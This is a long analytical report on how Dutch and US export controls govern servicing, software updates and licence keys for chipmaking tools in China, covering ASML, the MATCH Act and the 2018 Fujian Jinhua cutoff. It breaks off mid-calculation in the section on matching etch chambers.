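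Nikon, ASML's Japanese rival, is more open about how it divides up such functions. Its American subsidiary, Nikon Precision, lists a correction for the distortion of each shot as an add-on to another overlay option. It sells one alignment program in kits of one, five or ten keys.

Software can speed up a machine only as far as its hardware allows. To reach 295 wafers an hour with the NXT:2050i, ASML redesigned the wafer stage and gave it a more powerful motor, changes that software can't make to an older scanner. The parts for such an upgrade have to pass through customs, and someone has to install them, whereas a software upgrade can be sent abroad over a network. A government that wants to keep a scanner at its present performance therefore has to control software as well as parts.

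### Which updates need a Dutch licence

The Dutch government controls both. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) recounts that the government has blocked sales of EUV scanners to China since 2019 and tightened its rules on the better immersion scanners in September 2023. Those rules covered the NXT:2000i and later models. Late in 2023 the government also partly revoked a licence for two DUV models bound for China. An export licence can therefore be revoked between the order and the delivery.

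On 6 September 2024, the Dutch government extended its export license requirement to two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) presents this as a technical change with no expected effect on the company's finances. ASML would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licenses to ship these models.

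Four days later, the Dutch foreign ministry confirmed that ASML needs a licence to send spare parts and software updates for any controlled machine, including those already in China, according to a Reuters report carried by AJOT, an American transport journal. The requirement also covers software and technology developed specially for the equipment, and since September 2024 it has applied to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The ministry indicated that it wasn't planning further restrictions on servicing.

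The rule applies regardless of a fab's software licence. It covers fixes for faulty software as well as improvements, but it doesn't affect the version already running in the machine.

People were confused about this at the time. Graphien, a pseudonymous writer with decades in the industry, thought in *Lithography* that Dutch licences covered only physical goods, so servicing had no expiry date. The ministry's statement contradicts this for software and technology. It is less clear about an engineer who visits a fab without bringing new parts or software, because the engineer's advice might or might not count as controlled technology.

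In January 2025, the Netherlands widened its controls to cover more equipment, mainly certain measuring and inspection tools. This could also affect overlay, because the feedback loop depends on accurate measurements. In November 2025, the European Union added some of the Dutch controls, including those on immersion scanners, to its own list, so every member state now requires a licence. ASML reported no change for its scanners, which already needed one. The United States separately controls software that raises a scanner's productivity.

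The work ASML still does in China is the main evidence of what the Dutch government has allowed under these rules. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, which relays a *Financial Times* investigation from around the end of 2025, reports that ASML could at that time provide basic maintenance and support but couldn't carry out upgrades that would improve performance beyond narrow limits.

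ASML was apparently still servicing Chinese customers' machines in late November 2026. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports on the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress that would bar ASML from servicing machines already sold to Chinese customers. The bill's supporters would have little reason to include this ban if the servicing had already stopped.

ASML's sales figures are consistent with this account, but they are weak evidence because they combine new machines with services, and controlled models with unrestricted ones. China's share of revenue fell from 36.1 percent in 2024 to 29.1 percent in 2025, and the company expects about 20 percent in 2026. Because total revenue grew quickly, revenue from China fell much less sharply, from roughly 10.2 billion euros in 2024 to 9.5 billion in 2025, and would be about 9 billion in 2026.

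This evidence suggests that the Dutch government has broadly let ASML repair controlled scanners in China but has stopped it from improving them. The evidence doesn't include how many applications the government approved or refused, or how long each took. A slow approval can also do damage if a scanner stands idle in the meantime. Repair and improvement are also hard to separate in software. An update that fixes a fault in the alignment program may well give the machine better overlay than it had when new.

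### The machines that were expected to stop in 2025

In 2024, before the ministry's clarification, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government planned to let some of ASML's servicing and parts licences for China expire at the end of the year. Tom's Hardware then warned in *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* that the affected scanners might become inoperable by 2025. It expected severe disruption at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which allegedly used them to make advanced processors for Huawei.

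The general stoppage didn't happen. According to the later report on upgrades, which relies on the *Financial Times* for this, China's most advanced production lines still depended on immersion scanners, and engineers were improving the scanners. The American effort to ban servicing in late 2026 also makes sense only if many of the machines were still working.

The prediction assumed that ASML's support would end and that a scanner without support would fail within months. Support seems to have largely continued. The scanners still received basic maintenance, so their survival doesn't test the second assumption and is poor evidence that China could manage without ASML.

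Graphien expected that, if support had ended, the affected machines would have worked well into 2025 and perhaps beyond, but that each would eventually have become useless for lack of parts. Immersion scanners can often run for months without maintenance, and for much longer before they need a spare part. Chinese fabs could also have used the last months of 2024 to stockpile parts.

A rough calculation shows how such a decline might look. Suppose that, once every two years on average, each scanner needs a part that the fab can't obtain, and that these failures occur at random. The share of scanners still running after t years is e^(−t/2). About 12 percent would have stopped after three months, 39 percent after one year and 63 percent after two. The two-year average is invented, and a fab could slow the decline by using parts from stopped scanners to repair others. But even a complete end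 to support on 1 January 2025 would probably have left most of the machines working for much of that year.

Scanners can last for decades with maintenance. ASML estimates that about 95 percent of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. It wants to keep the PAS 5500, a model from the early 1990s, running until at least 2035. To do so, ASML has had to redesign obsolete electronics, recover lost documentation and reverse engineer parts of its own machines, because the engineers who understood them were retiring. A customer cut off from ASML would face the same problems sooner and know less about the design.

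According to the report on upgrades, Chinese fabs have nevertheless bought wafer stages, optical parts, sensors and control subsystems on secondary markets. Some came from scanners dismantled outside China. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, install and calibrate the parts to improve overlay, stability and throughput, the same improvements ASML's own packages offer.

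This weakens the effect of the Dutch rules, though it is uncertain by how much. The report gives no measured gain in overlay or wafers per hour. It also doesn't explain how the engineers get ASML's embedded software to work with a different stage or sensor, which may be the hardest part. A new stage moves slightly differently, so the software needs new calibration data before it can position a wafer to within a few nanometres. An identical part from a dismantled scanner should cause fewer problems than a newly designed one.

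### The reported off switch

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, its biggest EUV customer, had ways to disable EUV scanners if China invaded Taiwan. The story, which the Taipei Times carried, covered only EUV machines and relied on anonymous sources. Two people said American officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with Dutch and Taiwanese officials. Two others said that when the Dutch government met with ASML, the company reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely. The sources also said the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion to assess the risks.

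Nobody confirmed this on the record. Spokespeople for ASML, TSMC and the Dutch ministry responsible for foreign trade declined to comment. The White House National Security Council and the US defence and commerce departments didn't answer emails.

The story is still fairly credible as an account of what ASML told the Dutch government, since two people described the reassurance. It is much weaker evidence that a remote shutdown would work in a war, because the sources described no test and ASML had good reason to reassure the government.

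They also revealed very little about how the shutdown would work. An EUV scanner needs regular servicing and updates, and ASML can supposedly force it to shut down remotely as part of this. That description fits at least three arrangements, which would work quite differently in an invasion.

ASML might disable a scanner by sending a command over a live connection. This would work within moments, but an invader or the fab's own staff could cut the connection first. ASML might instead send an update that disables the machine, which would also need a connection and probably someone at the fab to install it. Or the scanner might need a permission that ASML renews periodically, like a term software licence. It would then stop by itself if the renewals ended, even without a connection. But an earthquake that severed communications for long enough could also halt TSMC's production, so TSMC would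 have good reason to refuse such a design.

The phrase about forcing a shutdown remotely best fits the live command, but this is a guess based on a few words. According to the report, TSMC also has ways to disable the machines. Its engineers work next to them and could do so without help from the Netherlands.

It is also unclear how long a shutdown would last. If it only disabled the software, the optics and stages would remain intact, and whoever held the fab could try to restart the scanner. They would have to alter or replace very complex software without ASML's help, which might take years or might be easier than ASML expects. Physical damage would be harder to undo, but the sources mentioned none.

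Graphien suggested a milder remote intervention for immersion scanners in China, but gave no sign that ASML had used it. Many improvements in overlay came from software, such as better correction algorithms or additional measurements, so ASML could remove them with an update sent from its factories. Worsening the overlay to 2.5 nm, the limit that Graphien gives for unrestricted machines, might let ASML keep supporting scanners that it otherwise couldn't. A later update could restore the performance if the rules changed or the fab sold the machine abroad. A commenter on the article doubted that the downgrade would hold, since Chinese engineers might restore the performance themselves.

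Ending support would disable an EUV scanner more slowly than a shutdown command, but it would be harder to evade. Bloomberg's sources said these machines need such frequent upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. They didn't say whether "quickly" means days or months. If it means weeks, an off switch would add little, because an invader could make chips on the captured machines only briefly. The switch would matter more if TSMC had a large stock of parts on site.

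In June 2026, ASML cited this need for support after the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told its executives that an EUV scanner might be operating in China. ASML denied ever having shipped one there. According to Gore-Langton, it argued that the machines weigh about 180 tonnes and need constant servicing, so nobody could easily move one, let alone run it, without ASML knowing. The US government has published no evidence for its suspicion.

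In Gore-Langton's account, ASML doesn't mention being able to switch a machine off, but that is weak evidence that it can't. A smuggled scanner would presumably have no connection to ASML, so a remote command couldn't reach it. ASML also sells its machines for more than 200 million euros each and has little to gain from telling buyers it can shut them down.

TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had already said in a 2022 CNN interview that "nobody can control TSMC by force," because an invasion would leave its factory inoperable. The Taipei Times, which misdates the interview to September 2023, treats the remark as a hint that an invader would find the machines out of order. Liu himself said the factory would stop working because it depends on constant contact with companies abroad, which supply software and diagnosis among other things.

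Liu's claim is about losing support, and it would hold even without an off switch. He was also trying to discourage an attack, so he had reason to put it strongly. TSMC depends less on outside support than he implied, at least for routine work. ASML offers some customers joint service contracts, under which the customer's engineers do part of the maintenance and have access to the machine's system. An invader would need those engineers to stay and cooperate, and even they would eventually run out of parts.

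## US export rules on licence keys, updates and remote service

American rules cover much more of a fab's software than the Dutch rules on scanner updates, which mostly concern one company. This is because several of the largest makers of etchers, deposition systems and inspection tools are American, as are many sellers of factory software. The American rule that deals most directly with software is *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that decides which exports need a licence, and took effect on 2 December 2024.

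Whether a vendor needs an export licence depends on what it is sending, who will receive it, and what they will use it for. The bureau gives each controlled product a code. Codes starting with 3B cover chipmaking equipment, those with 3D cover software, and those with 3E cover technology, meaning technical knowledge. The receiver matters most if it is on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. For most listed companies, the requirement covers everything under US jurisdiction, including software that other Chinese companies can receive without a licence.

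### A key counts as the software it opens

Section 734.19 of the export regulations used to deal only with passwords and similar access information. If a fab already had a program, the vendor could therefore argue that the licence key needed to keep it running, a few lines of text, was not an export of software.

The new paragraph, 734.19(b), rules this out. A key that grants or renews permission to use software or hardware now has the same classification as that software or hardware. A key for hardware is classified under the corresponding software code. A vendor that would need an export licence to send a program therefore also needs one to send its key. The bureau calls the paragraph a clarification, which implies that vendors should already have been treating keys this way.

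Suppose a Chinese fab runs its run-to-run controllers on an American program with a yearly key. The program needs no export licence when the fab buys it, but the US government adds the fab to the Entity List mid-year.

| Date | Event | What happens to the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | The vendor sends a key for the year | It runs, and the vendor needs no export licence |
| 1 July | The fab joins the Entity List | It keeps running on the key it already has |
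| 1 September | The vendor releases a new version | The fab stays on the old version unless the vendor gets an export licence |
| 31 December | The key expires | It stops unless the vendor has a licence to send a new key |

The rule applies even if the fab already had access to the software. The bureau's explanation specifically includes a listed company that has used the software before and needs a key to continue. But nothing in the paragraph requires the vendor to disable a key it has already issued. The listing therefore stops the software only when the existing key expires, and that date depends on a commercial contract that the officials may never have seen.

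If the listing date is unrelated to the renewal date, a yearly key lasts another six months on average, and a three-year key another 18. A fab with several keyed programs will start losing them sooner. If it has n yearly keys with randomly spread renewal dates, the first expires after 12/(n + 1) months on average. With five keys, the first expires after two months on average and the last after ten.

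Perpetual licences are much safer, but a fab that holds one can still need a new licence file from the vendor. Cimetrix's connectivity software, for example, locks 30 days after someone replaces the tool's computer unless the fab gets a new file. That file lets the fab use the software, so on a plain reading of 734.19(b) the vendor would need an export licence to send it to a listed fab.

A vendor with an export licence for a program can also send the keys for it until the licence expires, unless the licence excludes them. The bureau says this permission doesn't cover upgrades, so a fab could be legally allowed to keep running a program but not to upgrade it.

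The paragraph does not cover keys that unlock dormant functions in a product the customer is already using. This is a large omission for fabs, because many of the options toolmakers sell work this way. The bureau left these keys under its existing policies, which vary between product categories, and warned that adding a feature can change a product's classification. It also asked companies to comment on how these keys should relate to the ones the paragraph covers. A toolmaker selling a speed option therefore has to work out whether the faster machine, or the software that makes it faster, falls under a stricter code.

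### Computational lithography and the 1 percent test

The same rule created category 3D993, which can catch a speed option of this kind. It has four parts:

- software for developing or producing the equipment in category 3B993, which includes some of the less advanced immersion DUV scanners and certain etchers, deposition systems and inspection tools;
- chip design software for multipatterning, in which a fab prints one dense layer through several exposures;
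- computational lithography software for DUV masks;
- software designed or modified to raise a controlled scanner's output by more than 1 percent.

Computational lithography predicts how light will blur a pattern on its way to the wafer, and changes the shapes on the mask to compensate. The smallest line a scanner can print in a regular pattern of lines and equal gaps is roughly

width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

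The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For an immersion DUV scanner, the wavelength is 193 nm and the aperture is about 1.35. The factor k depends on everything else in the process and can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. At k = 0.28 the width is 40 nm, and at the limit it is about 36 nm. Better computation helps a fab work closer to the limit and split a layer into several masks, which is how fabs make features smaller than a single exposure allows.

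The bureau's earlier controls on such software covered only EUV. It extended them because the software can take DUV below 40 nm, and because some versions provide a digital model of the fab that engineers can use to tune the whole process. ASML, one of the suppliers, bought the Californian firm Brion in 2007 to enter this business, so some of its software may need an American licence as well as a Dutch one.

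The productivity test limits a scanner that prints 200 wafers an hour to two extra wafers an hour. ASML's 2011 performance package for the NXT:1950i raised output by 14 percent, so even a small part of such an upgrade would exceed the limit.

The test applies to output "averaged over any time interval", which makes repairs harder to classify. Suppose a scanner prints 200 wafers an hour but a software fault leaves it idle for 5 percent of the week, so it averages 190. A fix that cuts the idle time to 3 percent raises the average by 2.1 percent, to 194, without changing the scanner's top speed. Read literally, the test could cover the fix if the vendor designed it to increase output. The vendor could reply that it designed the fix only to restore normal operation, and the rule's text doesn't settle the question.

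### Running a tool and building one

The bureau treats software for using a tool differently from software for developing or producing one. In US export law, "use" covers operating, installing, maintaining and repairing a product. "Production" of a chipmaking tool means building the tool, not making chips with it.

| Category | Equipment it relates to | Covers software for using the tool? |
|---|---|---|
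| 3D002 | Many of the most tightly controlled tools, including advanced scanners | Yes |
| 3D992 | Selected tools from the same group | No, only for developing or producing them |
| 3D993 | Less advanced immersion scanners and other tools with uses in older chips | Not generally, but it does cover the productivity and mask software above |
| 3D994 | Certain ion implanters and optical measuring tools | No, only for developing or producing them |

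An ordinary update for an advanced etcher may therefore need a licence under 3D002, while a similar update for a less advanced one doesn't fall under 3D993. This difference favours fabs over China's own toolmakers, which would want the development software. The bureau explained that 3B993 equipment has legitimate uses in making older kinds of chip, and that it didn't justify a China-wide licence requirement.

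The distinction doesn't protect a fab on the Entity List, because the licence requirement for listed fabs usually covers ordinary operating software too. Other rules restrict exports to Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, whether or not they are on the list. Where the rules require a licence for software in these four categories, the only exception available for exports to China is a narrow one for government use.

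Technical help can need a licence even if the vendor sends no software. Since October 2022, the bureau has restricted how Americans and American companies can support the production of certain advanced chips in China. An American toolmaker may need a licence for its engineer to talk a Chinese fab through a fault on a video call. A 2023 amendment exempts individual Americans who work for companies based in allied countries such as the Netherlands, so ASML can still use its American staff.

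Software written abroad is harder for the US government to control. The 2024 rule extended US jurisdiction to more foreign-made equipment, on the grounds that it contains chips made with American tools. But the rule's two new provisions cover only commodities, a term that excludes software in US export law. They also largely exempt exporters in listed countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, whose governments can impose their own controls. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker that writes an update at home, with no American code in it, is therefore subject mainly to its own government's export controls.

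### Forty days without American design software

In May 2025, the US government briefly required vendors to withhold chip design software from China. Engineers use this software to lay out a chip and check it before a fab makes it. The American companies Synopsys and Cadence dominate the market, along with a division of the German company Siemens that grew out of the American firm Mentor Graphics. China accounted for about 16 percent of Synopsys's revenue and 12 percent of Cadence's in the previous financial year.

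The Commerce Department imposed the restriction through letters to the companies, without publishing a new rule. Cadence told investors that a letter of 23 May required it to get an export licence before supplying ordinary design software or the related technology to anyone in China. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and withdrew its financial forecasts the same day. Because a licence key has the same export classification as the software it unlocks, the restriction also applied to renewals. When the bureau wrote section 734.19(b) six months earlier, it had named keys for design tools as one of its reasons.

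Synopsys interpreted the letter broadly. According to press accounts of an internal memo, it told staff in China to stop sales and services and to take no new orders. Chinese customers also reportedly lost access to its support website, where they normally download updates and look up known faults. Siemens restricted access to some of its software and technology. Cadence disclosed less about what it had cut off.

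Customers could keep running programs they had already installed as long as their keys were valid. The department withdrew the restriction on 2 July, after China and the United States agreed on a trade framework in which China would ease its restrictions on rare earth exports. All three companies then began restoring access or said they had restored it.

The 40 days between the first letter and the withdrawal were too short to show much about expiring keys. Design companies often buy licences for two or three years. If renewal dates were evenly spread, about 4 percent of three-year keys would have expired in that time, or 11 percent of one-year keys. Most customers would have lost updates and support but not the programs. The actual shares could differ, because some vendors issue short-lived keys under long contracts.

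The best-documented harm was to one vendor, Synopsys. In September 2025, it reported that revenue from its ready-made circuit designs, which chip designers buy to put into their own chips, had fallen about 8 percent from a year earlier. It said the restrictions had disrupted the start of new design projects in China, but it also blamed problems at a large foundry customer and some of its own product decisions. Its shares fell by more than a third the next day. Cadence, which faced the same restrictions, had raised its forecast for the year in July, which suggests that they explain only part of Synopsys's trouble.

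When news of the restriction broke, investors also bid up shares in Chinese rivals such as Empyrean, an early sign of the long-term cost to the American companies. The rise reflected investors' expectations, but it is weak evidence that Chinese designers could switch. An engineer halfway through a complex chip can't easily move the work to another company's programs.

Design software is a good stand-in for fab software that runs on ordinary servers under term licences, such as a manufacturing execution system (MES) or a run-to-run controller. The vendor controls both through keys, updates and a support website, and a government letter could stop all three at once. However, the damage would come much sooner in a fab. Wafers would be waiting between steps within hours of a fab losing its MES, whereas a designer who loses a program for a month delays a chip that may be a year from production.

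Design software is a poor proxy for a tool controller. Toolmakers usually license controller software for as long as the fab has the tool, so 40 days without renewals might not stop any tools. If the controller did fail, however, the fab would have fewer alternatives than a design company, which can keep an older version of its software running on a spare server. A fab can't run an etcher on another vendor's program.

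Computational lithography falls somewhere between the two. Like design software, it runs on servers, and Synopsys and Siemens both sell it. A fab that lost it could keep printing with the masks it already had, but would struggle to prepare good masks for a new advanced chip.

### Yearly approvals for Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC

Foreign companies' fabs in China depend on the same American vendors. Samsung and SK hynix make memory chips there, and TSMC has a fab in Nanjing. For several years these plants were "validated end users", which meant they could receive specified American products without a separate licence for each shipment.

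In August 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would end this status for the Korean companies' plants on 31 December, and TSMC disclosed soon afterwards that Nanjing would lose it too. The department said it intended to grant licences for operating the companies' existing fabs, but not for expanding capacity or upgrading technology. It expected the change for the Korean plants to produce about 1,000 extra licence applications a year. Around the turn of the year, it replaced the standing permissions with annual approvals for 2026, so the companies did not have to apply for each shipment.

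The approvals are confidential, so outsiders can't tell exactly which software they cover. Public accounts described them mainly as permission to bring in chipmaking equipment. But in US export law, an "item" can be a physical product, software or technology, and an approval for items in general would cover all three. By the logic of 734.19(b), an approval for a program would also cover its keys.

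The department's policy on upgrades matters most for software. A fix that keeps a tool at its normal output counts as operating the fab. A new version that lets the same tool make a denser memory chip looks more like a technology upgrade, even if the vendor delivers it the same way. Many updates do both. To avoid a dispute, a company would have to ask vendors to separate fixes from upgrades, which the vendors may not be able to do.

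A yearly approval also means that renewing a yearly key depends on two expiry dates, the key's and the approval's. If the approval expires on 31 December and the key on 28 February, the program will still run in January, but the vendor can't send the next key without a new approval or a separate licence. Fabs can reduce this risk by renewing keys early, if the vendor agrees.

The 2026 approvals expire on 31 December 2026, so the companies need new permission to receive controlled products in 2027. It is unclear whether the department has granted it. If the department refused, the plants' installed tools and valid keys would still work on 1 January. The refusal would first affect the plants when they needed a controlled part, an update or a renewal.

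### What the MATCH Act would add

The MATCH Act mainly targets the exemption for exporters in allied countries. The U.S. House of Representatives' version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would press countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. If they didn't, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' products. The details below come from a draft dated 27 March 2026, and negotiators have since changed at least the part about servicing.

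The draft defines servicing very broadly. It covers work done in person or remotely, including installation, calibration, repair, testing, diagnosis, training, and updates to software or firmware (the low-level code stored in a tool's electronics). It also covers process adjustments, troubleshooting and sharing good maintenance practice, so a toolmaker's engineer couldn't avoid the restriction by giving advice about a recipe over the phone. The draft doesn't list licence keys, but 734.19(b) already deals with them wherever the software is under US jurisdiction.

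The draft would require a licence for all servicing at "covered facilities", with a policy of refusing applications. These include fabs that make advanced chips in China or a few other countries. They also include any facility that certain companies, such as Huawei and the chipmaker Hua Hong, own or control, or have ever owned or controlled. This second category applies however advanced the chips are, so it would cover an old Hua Hong fab making simple ones. A separate provision would restrict sales and servicing of selected equipment throughout China. It would cover all immersion DUV scanners regardless of their overlay, removing the present distinction between better and worse models.

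#### Foreign-owned fabs

Existing fabs in China are exempt from the countrywide controls if a company based outside China, with no Chinese parent, still owns and operates them. This should protect the Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC plants. Any fab these companies built after the bill became law would not be exempt, and an existing fab would lose its exemption if a Chinese company bought it.

The definition of covered facilities exempts existing foreign-owned fabs from the advanced-chip group but not from the group based on company ties, which include joint development agreements with Chinese toolmakers. Read literally, the definition could bring a foreign chipmaker's Chinese fab under the servicing restrictions if the chipmaker signed such an agreement. The drafters may not have intended this, and the final text may differ. The exemption wouldn't replace the yearly approvals, which come from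 separate rules.

#### The deadline for allies

The draft gives American officials 60 days to list the equipment and facilities. By day 150, they must certify to Congress that every allied supplier country has adopted matching controls. If any haven't, officials must instead name those countries and impose American controls on exports from them. Officials may extend the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps. If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, that deadline would be 19 May 2027, or 17 August with the full extension. The act would expire after five years.

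The delay would give Chinese fabs time to prepare, so the draft requires officials to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling before they can extend the deadline. In five months, fabs can stockpile parts and install the latest software, but they would still need engineers to diagnose faults that occur later.

Washington could enforce the controls on a Dutch company partly through its American suppliers. The draft would let officials restrict how foreign toolmakers use essential components that are already under US jurisdiction. ASML makes light sources for its scanners in San Diego, so it couldn't simply ignore an American order. The draft would also extend US jurisdiction to foreign products that have any controlled American content or contain chips presumably made with American technology, which would cover nearly all modern tools.

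The Dutch government objects most to this reach. It holds that each country should decide its own export controls, and members of the Dutch parliament have backed it, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami. The Dutch already license scanner exports and updates, so the dispute is largely about who sets the controls and how strict they should be.

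The bill's sponsors reply that uneven controls leave gaps. If American toolmakers have to stop serving a Chinese fab and a foreign rival doesn't, the fab loses little and the rival gains a customer. The draft therefore presents matching controls as a matter of fair competition as well as security. The competition argument is strong for etchers and deposition systems, where American and Japanese companies compete directly, but weaker for immersion scanners, which no American company makes.

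#### Would a servicing ban slow China down?

Supporters of tighter controls also argue that servicing foreign tools helps China replace them. In *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) argues that China's new immersion scanners aren't ready for production but that continued American and allied servicing is speeding up their development. One plausible reason is that a toolmaker needs a working fab to test its machines. If ASML's scanners print most layers reliably, a Chinese fab can try a domestic scanner on one layer and compare the results.

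ASML, by contrast, has called the bill a bad idea and says that a forced cutoff would push China to develop its own equipment faster. In a letter to Congress, described in The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026), the Dutch parliament similarly warned that Washington risks undermining the technological lead it wants to protect.

A ban on servicing could both hurt Chinese fabs and help Chinese toolmakers, over different periods. The fabs would suffer within months or years, since no domestic scanner is ready to replace ASML's. They would also lose any remaining reason to prefer ASML, and the money they now spend on its service could go to Chinese suppliers. But China has been funding its own toolmakers heavily for years, so a ban might add little to their growth. Nobody has good evidence on how much it would add, and ASML has a commercial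 interest in the answer.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), citing the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, reports that up to 9 billion dollars of ASML's sales are at risk. That is nearly everything ASML expects to sell in China this year. The figure is best read as an upper limit, because ASML also sells older, dry scanners there, and the controls might not cover some of them.

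Chiu also argues that existing export rules give Washington a way to respond. That would make a new law less necessary, though export rules are easier than a law for a president to trade away in negotiations with China, as happened with the restriction on design software.

#### Where the bill stands

As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act is not law. Its supporters are trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the version that the full House had passed by mid-October with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. Leaders of both chambers have since been negotiating a common text.

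Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the group includes the MATCH Act and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed. The leaders expected to release the defence package within days, after which both chambers would have to pass it and the president would have to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's prospects are good if it stays in the package. A year earlier, though, Nvidia successfully lobbied to have a different chip measure removed.

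Faisal also reports that the negotiators kept the 150-day deadline but softened the servicing rules, so that ASML and similar companies would need American permission to service restricted tools in China instead of being banned from doing so. This account comes from a small news site that relies partly on Bloomberg, and the final wording isn't public. The March draft already required a licence, but its policy of refusing applications made the requirement a ban. The change presumably removes or weakens that policy.

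## Fujian Jinhua in 2018: vendor support withdrawn before production

In October 2018, the US government cut off one new Chinese fab from American tools, parts, software and engineers, much as the MATCH Act would do to many fabs at once. Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit had built the fab in the city of Jinjiang to make dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory in phones and computers. The fab had a pilot line but hadn't begun volume production.

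### One-twelfth of the planned output

Jinhua was founded in February 2016 with $5.65 billion of state funding, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. United Microelectronics Corporation, et al* (2018). The fab was meant to process 60,000 wafers a month. Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018) put the pilot line at 5,000 usable wafers a month and the staff at about 1,000.

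Jinhua relied on the Taiwanese contract chipmaker UMC for its technology. Under a 2016 agreement, UMC would develop a DRAM process at its own fab in Tainan, using equipment that Jinhua supplied, and the two companies would own the result jointly (Design & Reuse, *UMC Halts R&D Project with China Chipmaker*, 2018). According to the indictment, Jinhua would provide $300 million for the equipment and pay UMC another $400 million as the work progressed. UMC (2018) described the process as 32 nm technology, already a few generations old when the project began, and said that close to 300 people had worked on it at times.

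The project seems to have been running late before the US government intervened. In *China DRAM startup gearing up for production in 2018*, Zhang expected all the equipment to be in place as early as July and volume production to start in the third quarter. In November, Bloomberg reported that the deadline for full production was still some months away.

Engineers from ASML and KLA were advising Jinhua on how to use their equipment. Applied Materials and Lam Research, an American maker of etchers and deposition systems, also had staff there, and the Beijing toolmaker Naura was delivering products. The pilot line therefore probably had tools from all five companies, but nobody has published a list, and the models, quantities and how many had passed acceptance tests are unknown.

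There is no public evidence that Jinhua had qualified a complete DRAM process. According to the indictment, Chen Zhengkun, who led the project at UMC and later became Jinhua's president, announced in October 2016 that UMC had transferred its 32 nm design technology to Jinhua. The project was only months old then, so the transfer is very unlikely to have included a process ready for production.

UMC's write-off of 406 million Taiwan dollars, roughly 13 million US dollars, is a better clue. Jinhua owed UMC the money for reaching a development milestone, but UMC's executives didn't say what the milestone was on the earnings call for the last quarter of 2018, when they reported the write-off. The pilot line's 5,000 wafers are also inconclusive, because a wafer can get through every step and still carry few working chips.

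### The listing and the departures

The U.S. Department of Commerce announced on 29 October 2018 that it was adding Jinhua to the Entity List, effective the next day. According to its *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd to the Entity List* (2018), the department acted because Jinhua was close to completing a large amount of DRAM capacity, probably with technology of American origin, and it feared that the extra output would threaten American suppliers to the military.

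WorldECR (2018) reported that officials would by default deny the export licences that Jinhua's suppliers now needed. The rule (GovInfo, 2018) let shipments already on their way to a port continue. This exemption did not cover engineers already in the fab, whose advice could also need a licence.

Applied Materials' staff left on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's sources. KLA and Lam Research also recalled their engineers. ASML's staff left within days, abandoning their work on a second production line. Many Jinhua employees found out only after the engineers had gone. ASML, a Dutch company, wouldn't comment on why it had followed an American order, but a plausible reason is that its scanners contain American parts.

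UMC stopped work on 31 October. Reuters' *Taiwan's UMC halts R&D with Chinese semiconductor firm after U.S. ban* (2018) quotes its promise to suspend research for Jinhua until the authorities allowed it to resume. UMC had its own reasons to be careful, because it had American customers to keep and was Jinhua's co-defendant in the indictment, which accused both companies of stealing trade secrets from the American memory maker Micron.

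The suspension also idled the development tools in Tainan. UMC's executives said the equipment wasn't theirs and they weren't touching it. If it belonged to Jinhua, as the agreement suggests, Jinhua had lost the use of its own tools because they were in another company's fab.

### From installation to volume production

The toolmakers' engineers had left during the period when a fab needs them most. When a tool arrives, they first assemble it, connect it to the fab's power, gas and exhaust, check for leaks, and calibrate the sensors and robots. The tool then has to pass an acceptance test against limits in the purchase contract, such as how even a film is and how many stray particles land on a wafer. Proving reliability takes many wafers. If a robot moves 1,000 without a fault, the fab can be about 95 percent confident that the true fault rate is below 0.3 percent.

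A new fab could measure the test wafers itself if its measuring tools already worked, but it usually couldn't calibrate the new tool, because calibration depends on service modes, passwords and special fixtures that the toolmaker controls. A half-installed tool may therefore be useless once the toolmaker's engineers leave.

Next, the toolmaker supplies a starting recipe, and its process engineers help the fab adapt it, as with the nitride furnace. Experienced engineers can adapt a recipe on their own if they have enough time and test wafers. Jinhua had some experienced engineers, because it recruited heavily from Taiwan's chipmakers and at one point planned to hire a third of its staff there. But they would have had to work out problems that the toolmaker had usually already seen at other fabs.

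#### Matching the chambers

The recipe must then give the same result in every chamber that runs it. Most etchers and many deposition systems have several chambers, and small differences in their parts affect the wafers. Suppose two chambers etch equal numbers of wafers. In each chamber the depth varies with a standard deviation of 1 nm, but the two averages are 3 nm apart. The combined standard deviation is

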